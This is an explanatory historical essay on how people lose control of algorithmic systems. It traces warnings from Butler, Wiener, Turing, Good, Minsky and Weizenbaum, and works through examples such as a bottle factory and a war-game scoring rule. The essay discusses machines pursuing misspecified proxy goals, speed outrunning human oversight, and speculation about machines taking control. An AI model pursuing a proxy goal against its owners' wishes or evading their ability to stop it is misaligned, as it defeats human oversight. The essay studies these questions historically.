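# Losing control of algorithmic systems: warnings and protests before modern AI safety

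## What it means to lose control of a machine

The people responsible for a system have lost control of it when they can no longer foresee, correct or stop what it does in time to prevent harm. The phrase "loss of control" is now used mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), and official bodies have begun to define it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Definitions also differ on how capable the machine must be. Some of those in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) apply only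 to very advanced future AI, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

The plain meaning of the phrase doesn't require AI, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people have long been able to lose control, even to systems far below superintelligence. A trading program that wrecks a market for twenty minutes doesn't meet the International Report's threshold, because its owners can still switch it off. But if losing control means harm that nobody could stop in time, the program qualifies when its owners switch it off only after the money is gone.

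A definition this broad covers many cases, even a truck with worn brakes. Chin and colleagues accept this, and in each case they ask who has lost control, and of what. A delivery company can control its deliveries without steering any of its trucks.

### A thermostat and some vocabulary

An algorithm is a list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. An office thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heater on below 18 degrees, and switches it off above 22. Automation means having a machine carry out steps that a person used to carry out, in this case turning the heater on and off. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) use "automation" only for machines that follow fixed rules with predictable results, and they point out that such machines turn people from operators into supervisors. They use "autonomy" for AI-driven systems that do a task without human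 intervention in a particular setting.

An algorithmic system is one or more computer programs together with the people, rules and machines through which their outputs take effect. If a computer ran the office heating, the system would consist of the program, the boiler, the caretaker and the landlord's rule that nobody else may touch the dial. The definition is this wide because a program has very little effect until somebody connects it to something like a boiler, a bank account or a missile.

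The thermostat also contains a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its later input. The heater warms the air, the warm air reaches the sensor, and the new reading switches the heater off. This loop keeps the temperature steady, but in other loops the output keeps growing. When somebody puts a microphone in front of its loudspeaker, for example, each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder until it becomes a howl.

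Suppose now that the thermostat's sensor is in the corridor. The staff want to be comfortable at their desks, but the thermostat responds to the corridor's temperature. That temperature is a proxy objective, the measurable target a system is given in place of what people want from it. If someone puts a photocopier under the sensor, its heat will make the thermostat turn the heating down, and the staff will be cold even though the thermostat is working correctly.

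Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. One example is a shivering visitor who decides the room must be warm because the display shows "20°". An override is any way for a person or a rule to stop or correct an automatic system, such as the off switch on the office heater or the brake pedal that cancels a car's cruise control.

Two more terms, opacity and tight coupling, apply to larger systems. A system is opaque when no person or small team can fully follow how it works. Anybody can understand the thermostat in five minutes, but there may be no person or small team left who fully understands a building-management program that a dozen contractors have patched over twenty years. A system is tightly coupled when its parts are linked so directly that a failure in one spreads before anyone can step in. Cars travelling a few metres apart on a motorway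 are tightly coupled, so one driver's mistake can wreck thirty of them.

### Knowing, having time, and being able to act

Control over a machine consists of knowing what it is doing, having time to act, and having an effective way to act. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists four conditions for controlling any process: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it good enough to estimate what each action will do. Observation and the model are both part of knowing what the machine is doing. The goal comes before the other conditions, since a person can keep a machine firmly to the wrong goal. Chin and colleagues describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Neither work lists time separately, although both discuss delay at length. Time deserves its own place because a person can have good information and good tools and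 still act too late.

Chin and colleagues use the example of a truck driver to show the separate failures. With the sun in his eyes, the driver cannot see the road. His brakes work and he may have a long road ahead, but he does not know when he needs to brake. False information does the same damage with less warning. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, the control room had a signal for a critical valve. Leveson explains that designers had wired such signals to show whether the valve had power, not whether it had moved.

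A car shows how lack of time can cause a loss of control. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers about 28 metres every second. If the driver takes a second and a half to react, the car travels 42 metres before the brakes engage, and on a dry road it needs roughly another 55 to stop. If there is a wall 80 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 55 kilometres an hour, even if the driver sees it at once and the brakes work perfectly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used a car and a wall to make the same point about computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Leveson divides the delay into four steps. Somebody or something has to detect the danger, measure it, diagnose it and respond, all before the loss occurs.

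The time-scale gap is the difference between how fast a system acts and how fast people can understand it and respond. Computers widen the gap by speeding up the action without making human diagnosis much faster. One way to avoid this problem is to use a safeguard that needs no diagnosis. Leveson gives the example of old railway signals with a weighted arm. If the cable broke, gravity pulled the arm to "stop" without anyone having to notice the fault.

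The third and simplest failure is having no means to act, like a driver who sees a wall half a kilometre away and presses the pedal, but the brakes are gone. The means can also be too weak, like a heater that copes with an ordinary winter but not a blizzard, or it can belong to somebody else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, and calls the result an illusion of control. Or using the means can do too much harm, as it would if a hospital switched off its heating in January. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as depending on a practical ability to detect, localise and interrupt a dangerous process while essential services keep running.

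Even all of this may not be enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also requires the person in charge to have self-control, which severe lack of sleep can take away, and to want to do the job properly. These requirements are the easiest for an organisation to fail to check, because a bored or exhausted supervisor looks much like an alert one as long as nothing goes wrong.

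### Three fears that people run together

People who say machines are getting out of hand may be afraid of losing their jobs, of the power machines give their owners, or of machines that nobody controls.

Wiener wrote about all three. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. This is the fear of losing one's job, and it involves no loss of control in the sense used here, because a loom that puts a weaver out of work may be doing exactly what the mill owner bought it to do.

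In the same book, Wiener feared that a small group might use machines, helpless in themselves, "to increase their control over the rest of the race" (quoted in Müller, 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*). Control would then pass from the many to the few, and the many might reasonably feel that they had lost something, but here too people would still control the machines.

The remaining fear is that no one controls the machine. This can happen when its owners cannot tell what it is doing, find out too late, or have no working way to stop it, even if the machine wants nothing and resists no one. A rough test is whether the machine would stop if its owner wanted it stopped tomorrow. If it would carry on, or if nobody would know which part to stop, the owner has lost control. Otherwise, the complaint is about the owner.

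A real case can involve both an institution's power over people and its loss of control over a machine. For example, a benefits office's program might wrongly mark a claimant as a fraud. The office is then exercising power over the claimant. If its clerks can neither explain the mark nor remove it, the office has also lost control of the program, and "the computer did it" is partly true, though still partly an excuse.

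In most of the episodes in the following sections, nobody was in control of the machine. But protesters have often objected to the owner's power instead, from the time of the Luddites, English machine-breakers whose grievances included pay and working conditions. The two problems need different remedies, which can conflict. An override that only the owner can use is a sound answer to a runaway machine, but it makes things worse for someone whose quarrel is with the owner.

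### Seven ways of losing control

Each of the following has a date at which somebody met the problem or put it into words.

- A wrong purpose: a system meets its proxy objective and defeats what people wanted, like the bottle factory that Wiener imagined in 1960, which bankrupts its owner with bottles nobody will buy.
- Too much speed: in November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live American missile-warning screens, and officers had minutes to work out that no attack was under way.
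- Programs nobody understands: in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned of large programs that had outgrown the understanding of everyone who worked on them.
- Programs that react to one another: in May 2010 American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes, a chain reaction that, as the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) recalled, investigators later blamed on computerised trading.
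- Decisions nobody can contest: in 1970 the United States Congress gave people a legal right to dispute what credit bureaus held on file about them.
- Operators out of practice: in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people ready for an emergency.
- Feeds that shape the behaviour they measure: in 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching for longer, and what people watched then guided what it showed them next.

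The seven overlap. Trading programs that react to one another usually do so too fast for anyone to follow, and an operator who is out of practice has more trouble with an opaque machine than with a simple one.

### From 1811 to 2014

Alongside these episodes, there is a longer history of people writing, organising and sometimes smashing machines. Most of the dates below appear in *Timeline of AI safety*; those for 1948, 1966 and 1968 come from Müller.

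| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1811 | Luddites begin breaking textile machines around Nottingham |
| 1863 | The English writer Samuel Butler suggests that machines may supplant humans as the dominant form of life |
| 1920 | The Czech play *R.U.R.* introduces the word "robot", along with a robot revolt that wipes out humanity |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in animals and machines |
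| 1960 | Wiener's article on automation appears in *Science* |
| 1965 | The mathematician I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better ones |
| 1966 | The Association for Computing Machinery, the American computer scientists' society, adopts guidelines for professional conduct |
| 1968 | The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asks how individuals can stay free of "anonymous powers" in a computerised world |
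| 1993 | The writer Vernor Vinge popularises the idea of an intelligence explosion |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute, with the aim of building a "friendly" AI |
| 2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute opens |

Modern AI safety is the research field on preventing harm from advanced AI. It did not begin in 2014, since the table shows that it had institutes well before then. This report stops at that year because the field then began to grow and change its methods. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the field's present era from shortly after *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Together with rapid progress in neural networks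 from 2012, the book drew researchers and money to the field, and researchers began to add experiments to what had been "largely theoretical" work.

Before 2014, someone worried about a warning computer or a credit file mostly worked alone or with colleagues in one trade. Bainbridge wrote for control engineers, and Weizenbaum had to write his own book to make his case. A few years after 2014, a person with similar worries about AI could join a research centre, apply for a grant and use a shared vocabulary. The year is still only a convenient dividing line. *Timeline of AI safety* puts the break at 2013, and some of the cases continue past both dates because companies and governments kept running programs they had installed earlier.

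## Wiener's warning about purpose and speed

Norbert Wiener combined two of these problems, the wrong purpose and excessive speed, in one argument. He presented it in a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960. Much of the article is about checkers (draughts).

Wiener wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected both the belief, which he ascribed to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and the comforting conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine's makers can step in or change its orders whenever they like.

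### A program that beat its author

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each legal move on a few features, such as how many pieces the player would have, how freely they could move and how much of the board they would command. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and makes the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats such a program can keep using it forever.

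Samuel's program could also change the weights. It kept a record of past games, periodically worked out which weights would have matched the wins better than the losses, and continued playing with those. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book finished in August 1963, Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible weightings of command, mobility and pieces. Two invented moves show the difference. Move A gains one point of command, and move B gains one point of mobility and two of pieces. Under the first weighting, A scores 9 and B scores 12, so the program plays B. Under the second, A scores 10 and B scores 7, so it plays A, although no programmer entered a preference for A.

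According to Wiener's article, a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

A board game is thin support for such a large claim. Samuel never lost control in the sense of being unable to stop the program. He could have switched the computer off at any point, and the program could do nothing except move checkers. Wiener also conceded in the book that Samuel was no expert player, and that with a little more instruction and practice he was able to beat the program again. But Samuel had lost the ability to predict the program, even though he had written every rule it followed. Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in winning.

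### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that understanding might take longer than the machine's task, possibly by years or generations, so any criticism of the machine would come too late to matter. He thought learning programs made this worse because the designer no longer has in mind many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

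Wiener used a medical comparison to explain why an off switch does not guarantee control of a machine. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they get no signal from their muscles and tendons about the position of their bodies. Wiener thought that the owner of a very fast machine could similarly have a working off switch but not know until too late that it was time to use it, because the machine processes data faster than anyone can follow.

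Wiener made the point again with the sorcerer's apprentice. In Goethe's poem, a lazy boy remembers enough of his master's magic to make a broom fetch water, but has forgotten the words that stop it. The water rises until the sorcerer comes home and says them. Wiener asked what would have happened if the boy had had to look for the spell in his master's library. It would have been there, but he might have drowned before he found it.

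### Wishes granted to the letter

The apprentice wanted the water, but in the other story Wiener retold, "The Monkey's Paw" by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a couple's wish is granted in a way they would never have wanted. They acquire a talisman that grants three wishes and first ask for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that he has died in the machinery and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish their son back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the last wish to send it away.

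Wiener read the story as showing that magic is literal-minded. It gives people what they asked for, which may be neither what they meant nor what they should have asked for, and he expected automatic machines to do the same. He therefore gave a warning that AI researchers would take up decades later. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and its actions cannot be undone, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

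Wiener's warning that a machine's purpose has to be right from the start applies when nobody can step in. A machine that people can watch and stop may do little harm even with a rather bad purpose, since somebody will correct it along the way.

Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons changed too quickly for past experience to help much. Designers would have to train it on war games, as officers do, and someone would have to define winning. If that definition differed from what people wanted for their country, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else they cared about, including the country's survival.

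A made-up scoring rule shows how easily this could happen. Suppose plan A destroys 90 enemy missile sites but loses 30 of the country's own cities, while plan B destroys 40 sites and loses no cities. If the rule gives one point for each site and ignores the cities, plan A wins by 90 to 40. A more careful designer might take off a point for each lost city, but plan A would still win, by 60 to 40. Plan B wins only if the rule takes off more than about 1.7 points per city. Someone has to choose that number in peacetime, and can find out whether it was high enough only by fighting the war.

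Missiles also removed the time in which a person might have noticed the mistake. The historian Sungook Hong (2004) notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president had two or three hours to recall bombers before they passed the point of no return, but only minutes to decide on a missile launch, and could not call the missiles back.

Wiener didn't know whether anyone was really planning to hand the decision to a learning machine. In the book he wrote that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with the idea. In February 1964, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said he would be very surprised if they were not. He had already broken with military research and was guessing from the outside. His advice did not depend on the guess. He said machines could usefully work out what would happen if someone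 pushed the button under many different circumstances, and in particular when not to push it.

### The arithmetic of the bottle factory

The more mundane example of a bottle factory best shows how purpose and speed combine. The owner sets the factory to produce as many bottles as possible, and learns that production should have stopped six months earlier only after a huge stock of unsaleable bottles has built up.

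Wiener gave no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative. The size of the mountain is

unsold stock = (output − demand) × delay

where output and demand are in bottles per week and delay is the number of weeks before the owner finds out and stops the machines. If the factory makes 1,000 bottles a week, customers buy 600 and the owner takes 26 weeks to notice, the stock is (1,000 − 600) × 26 = 10,400 bottles. If better machinery raises output to 10,000 a week and nothing else changes, it is (10,000 − 600) × 26 = 244,400.

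| Bottles made per week | Delay in weeks | Unsold bottles | Time to sell them at 600 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | 10,400 | about 17 weeks |
| 10,000 | 26 | 244,400 | nearly 8 years |
| 10,000 | 4 | 37,600 | a little over a year |

The machinery became ten times faster, but the unsold stock grew more than twentyfold, because demand, which had absorbed most of the slow factory's output, absorbs hardly any of the fast one's. To keep the loss at the original 10,400 bottles, the owner of the fast factory would have to notice the problem in less than eight days. Faster machinery leaves less time to catch a mistake in its instructions.

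The first part of the formula measures how far the proxy objective, maximum output, differs from the owner's goal of selling bottles. The delay is the owner's side of the time-scale gap. Because the formula multiplies the two, reducing either to zero makes the result zero. A factory that makes only what it sells can run unwatched for years, and an owner who checks the stock every evening can tolerate a bad target.

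One objection to the example is that a real owner would probably notice a quarter of a million bottles within days, since somebody has to stack them and rent a shed to store them. The example is more persuasive when the harm is harder to see, or when the people who see it have no way of telling the person who can stop the machine.

Wiener's remedies dealt mostly with the delay. He wrote in the book that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if necessary, and that the danger grows when designers build that checking into a machine nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would have hated to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. For translation, he proposed that the machine offer several versions of a sentence and a human expert choose among them. He thought "failsafe" design,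 which makes a device break down harmlessly, was useful but insufficient, since engineers can plan a harmless failure only for a danger they have already recognised.

### Butler, the unprinted essay, Turing and Good

Wiener credited the fear that machines might take over to Samuel Butler. Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name "Cellarius" in the New Zealand newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that watches had descended from bulky thirteenth-century clocks and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that people were breeding machines much as they bred animals, giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that over the ages people would become the inferior race.

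Butler expected the machines to look after people about as well as people look after horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed and repair them and to help them reproduce. He still called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove people were already slaves. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, but the last point is serious, because people can lose control even of machines that have no desires and follow every order if they depend on them too much to switch them off.

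Wiener thought that critics had dismissed Butler's warning too quickly. Machines supplied only power in 1863, he wrote, but by 1960 they also did some thinking and communicating. Wiener said that the catastrophe was coming nearer as machines became more capable, so Hong overstates his view in writing that the domination Butler had imagined became a reality in Wiener's article.

Wiener had given a similar but more lurid warning eleven years earlier, in an essay on the future of machines that he wrote for a newspaper in 1949. He redrafted it but never saw it in print. The archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hold an eight-page third version, *The Machine Age* by Wiener (1949). In a passage that Vice quotes, he warned that with machines that learn, every degree of independence is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He added that the genie would not willingly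 go back into the bottle, and that there was no reason to expect it to be well disposed towards people.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would keep what he called indexes of experiences, such as a list of the situations it had been in, what it had done in each and whether the result was good or bad. Samuel's program would later learn from its record of games in a broadly similar way. Once machines could think, Turing expected them to outstrip people before long and eventually take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which grew partly out of the letter to the newspaper.

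In another warning from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that people might keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even so they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing assumed that people would know which moments were strategic, and Wiener's example of the ataxia patient gives reason to doubt that.

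I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea furthest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

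Good did not mean this as a reason to stop, because he thought humanity's survival depended on building the machine early. But his proviso is awkward, because people would need a machine that was already under control to learn from it how to keep it under control. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had guessed that machines would begin to transform science in this way by 1978.

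Turing and Good were discussing machines cleverer than people, which nobody had built. Wiener sometimes discussed such machines too, but the failure in his bottle factory example could happen with only a few relays and a bad instruction.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 in an article with the word "refutation" in its title. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he began by rejecting the comparison with magic. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction.

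Samuel knew that his checkers program had surprised him, and he had an explanation. He argued that the machine can't take even the smallest step until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those under rules the programmer also specified. The program seems to want to command the board because Samuel told it to win and told it how to revise its weights in light of its results. On this account, nothing between those instructions and the surprising move needs a mind to explain it.

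He concluded that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

In its strongest form, the reply is also about blame. If machines have no purposes of their own, the people who chose to build them, program them and connect them to something are responsible for everything they do, and talking about a machine's defiance excuses those people. In the book, Wiener himself accused some admirers of automation of wanting to shift responsibility for dangerous decisions onto a device they could not fully understand.

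Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, made much the same argument as Samuel. In U.S. News & World Report in 1964, he compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. The press enjoyed the dispute, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. Samuel kept to his view, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

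### Whether the reply meets the argument

Samuel's reply seriously weakens part of what Wiener had written. Wiener's 1949 image of a genie that would not go willingly back into its bottle implies that the genie has a will. In the 1960 article, Wiener also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves. He argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and mentioned Greek philosophers who must have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. But Greek slaves had wishes of their own, and if machines have none, the comparison gives no reason to expect them to disobey.

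But Wiener's central argument does not depend on machines having a will, so Samuel's reply does not seem to weaken it. The argument requires only a badly stated purpose, a machine that pursues it faster than people can follow, and consequences that nobody can undo. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner specified. Samuel offered the reassurance that a machine's intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", but Wiener feared what programmers would specify.

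Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions weakens his argument. In the invented war game, sacrificing 30 cities is a subsidiary intention because it follows strictly from the instruction to score points, as a theorem follows from axioms. Yet nobody chose it, and perhaps nobody noticed it. In 1962, two years after Samuel's reply, Good wrote that the old claim that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do was becoming less convincing. He pointed to a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image, and he thought some such proofs were better than any their programmers would have come up with. The proof surprised people even though it followed from the rules. Samuel showed where a machine's behaviour comes from, but knowing this isn't enough to predict the behaviour.

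Fano's knife analogy has a similar problem, because a knife stops cutting when the hand stops moving, while the broom in Goethe's poem keeps working after the boy has changed his mind.

Samuel could have made a better objection about Wiener's evidence. Wiener's two main examples each support only half of his argument. The checkers program behaved in ways its author had not foreseen, but its purpose, winning at checkers, was the right one, and it could harm nobody. The bottle factory has the wrong purpose, but its behaviour is predictable. Only the war machine combines a wrong purpose with unforeseen behaviour and great speed, and Wiener could not show that anyone had built it. His argument that such a machine would be dangerous was sound, but in 1960 he had little evidence that people would make one.

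By 1964 Wiener's and Samuel's views were closer than the word "refutation" suggests. When the U.S. News interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, Wiener answered, "If we let them", and added that people would have to create the setup for this themselves. Samuel could have accepted that, but they still disagreed about how likely people were to create the setup by accident.

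Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death. The mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, had asked him to comment on a milder 1952 paper about automatic machinery. In the drafts, Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer had done a great deal of good. He told Masani that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

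He had some grounds for this view, since no learning machine had taken charge of the nuclear button by 1981, and computers had become useful in ways that Wiener in 1952 had thought beyond them. But only sixteen months earlier, a training scenario had appeared on live American missile-warning screens. No learning machine was involved and officers recognized the false alarm in time, so the incident doesn't prove Wiener right, though it does make "largely unjustified" seem a little premature.

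In one draft, Samuel also quoted a sentence from Wiener's 1952 paper, which said that the dangers of the machine do not come from any independent will and are merely "those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel judged that this conclusion was still valid, although computers had since grown far more complex. The bottle factory example requires no other premise about the nature of machines.

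## Programs that nobody fully understands

A large program has many authors, and it can reach a point where none of them understands it, even though each understood the lines they wrote. So even if Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in, it doesn't follow that anybody knows everything that went in.

### How it happens

An invented example shows how this happens. In 1970 Ann writes a program for a bank that charges £5 to every account that is overdrawn at the end of the day. In 1973 Ben's manager asks him to exempt the bank's own staff. Ben gives staff accounts the branch number 99, which no branch uses, and adds a line that skips the charge for branch 99. Then he leaves for another job. In 1979 the bank buys a smaller bank, and Carol has to add its accounts. She needs a spare branch number for them and chooses 99 because no branch uses it, so thousands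 of new customers pay no overdraft charges.

Ann, Ben and Carol all did their jobs, and a proofreader could read the whole program without finding a wrong line. The fault comes from how Ben's line interacts with Carol's choice, and the only person who knew about branch 99 has gone. If Dan discovers the problem in 1985, he will be tempted to add an exception that charges branch 99 when the account number begins with a 7, which will puzzle whoever works on the program after him.

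The number of possible connections in a program grows much faster than the number of parts. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, which makes 45 pairs for 10 parts and 499,500 pairs for 1,000. The parts in most pairs don't affect each other, but somebody has to know which ones do. The number of combinations of settings grows even faster. A program with 40 yes-or-no settings has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and testing a thousand every second would take about 35 years.

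Programmers deal with this mainly through modular design. They divide a program into groups of parts called modules and agree on a short list of requests that the rest of the program may make of each one. Someone working on a module then needs to know only its internals and these agreements. If the 1,000 parts are divided into 20 modules of 50, each module contains 1,225 pairs of parts and there are 190 pairs of modules, so the total falls from 499,500 to 24,690, about a twentieth.

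Large programs would hardly be possible without this method, but it works only while all the programmers connect their parts in the agreed ways. Ben's and Carol's work was connected through a number in a shared file, which no list of requests mentioned. David Parnas, a computer scientist who did much to develop modular design in the early 1970s, nonetheless argued in 1985 that nobody could write trustworthy software for a missile shield.

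### Black boxes and little courts

In a chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described opaque machines before he had an example of one. A Eurozine essay on the long history of complaints about such machines recounts his argument. No single person understands all the machinery of an industrial society, though society as a whole does. Lem thought cybernetics could go further and produce devices whose structure nobody understood. Engineers could still work out how the outputs of existing "black boxes" depended on their inputs. Lem expected them to fail with very large ones, because a highly complex system, like a society, may behave differently when the same situation recurs.

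That last step looks doubtful for an ordinary program, which always does the same thing from the same state with the same input. But a program that stores what has happened to it is seldom in the same state twice.

In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked the belief that nobody can program a computer without a precise idea of what it should do. One of his examples was a program by Bertram Raphael that answered questions about facts people had typed in. The word "has" can mean owning something or having it as a part, and the program chose a meaning by searching the facts it had already stored. After a user typed that a chain is part of a bicycle, the program classed a power saw's chain as part of the saw. The user then typed that John owns a chain. When the user next mentioned a cuckoo clock that has a chain, the program could not settle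 the meaning and asked the user to rephrase. By the same rules, it would have classed the chain as part of the clock if the user had mentioned the clock before John. Although Raphael wrote every rule, the program's interpretation depended on the order in which the user typed the sentences.

Minsky compared this routine to a small court that other parts of the program can appeal to. In a program with many such courts, he wrote, the programmer has only a sketchy idea of when each will be used.

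Minsky thought patches also made programs hard to understand. Warren Teitelman had written a program for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without anyone being eaten. His system let people add a rule against certain moves without knowing much about how the program already judged its moves. If a missionary still got eaten, they could study the whole program and fix it properly, or guess at the cause and add another rule. After enough guesses, Minsky wrote, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected this to get much worse once several people at separate terminals were adding rules to the same program. He therefore rejected Samuel's view that a program only does what its programmer told it to do, because there "isn't any one programmer."

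Minsky presented this mainly as good news, because it meant that people could get useful work out of machines without first knowing precisely how to do it. He conceded in a parenthesis that the patches might make a program worse and that perhaps no one could then fix it. His MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum built an argument on that possibility.

### Weizenbaum's two consequences

Weizenbaum had worked on large systems himself. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he joined General Electric in 1955 to help develop ERMA, which automated cheque handling at the Bank of America. The number of cheques Americans wrote each year had doubled in nine years, to eight billion in 1952, and banks could not keep up by hand. At MIT he later wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

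In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) described how organisations come to depend on programs that nobody understands. Teams build a gigantic system over many years, and most of their members have left or turned to other work by the time it comes into use. The system therefore becomes opaque just as people begin to rely on it. He had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon. Wiener had warned in 1960 that understanding might come too late to matter, and Weizenbaum thought this had happened.

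Weizenbaum saw two consequences. First, people make decisions by rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly. An officer can see which target the system has selected but cannot find anyone who can list the considerations behind the choice. Second, the rules become immune to change, because substantially altering a system that nobody understands will very probably stop it working altogether. Weizenbaum thought some operating systems, the programs that run a computer's basic functions, had already reached this point. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them to get rid of them. In a chapter on incomprehensible programs in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted by Eurozine, he concluded that such systems "can therefore only grow".

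The two consequences reinforce each other. People who are afraid to remove an old rule will add a new one to work around it, which makes the system harder to understand and the next person even less willing to remove anything.

Weizenbaum also claimed that "responsibility has altogether evaporated", because nobody answered any longer for the machine's output. As a boy he had heard his father settle arguments with "it is written", but he could read what was written, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems, he said, had no authors in that sense, so nobody could argue with them.

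Weizenbaum's claim is too strong as a statement about who is to blame, but it makes sense as a prediction about behaviour. When no one understands a system, everyone connected with it can honestly point to someone else, and the blame may fall on whoever is least able to pass it on. This happened when the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls caused by its Horizon software. Samuel's reply to Wiener still applies, because the people who chose to build the target-selection system and act on its results were answerable for it even if none of them understood the program. Weizenbaum himself thought computer scientists were responsible for what they built, and called the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway "thoroughly immoral".

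His evidence was thin. He described no decision in Vietnam whose reasons nobody could reconstruct, though secrecy would have made one hard to document. He reported that on 11 September 1971 a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. The error shows how much damage a mistake can do, but ordinary mistakes also happen in programs that people understand quite well.

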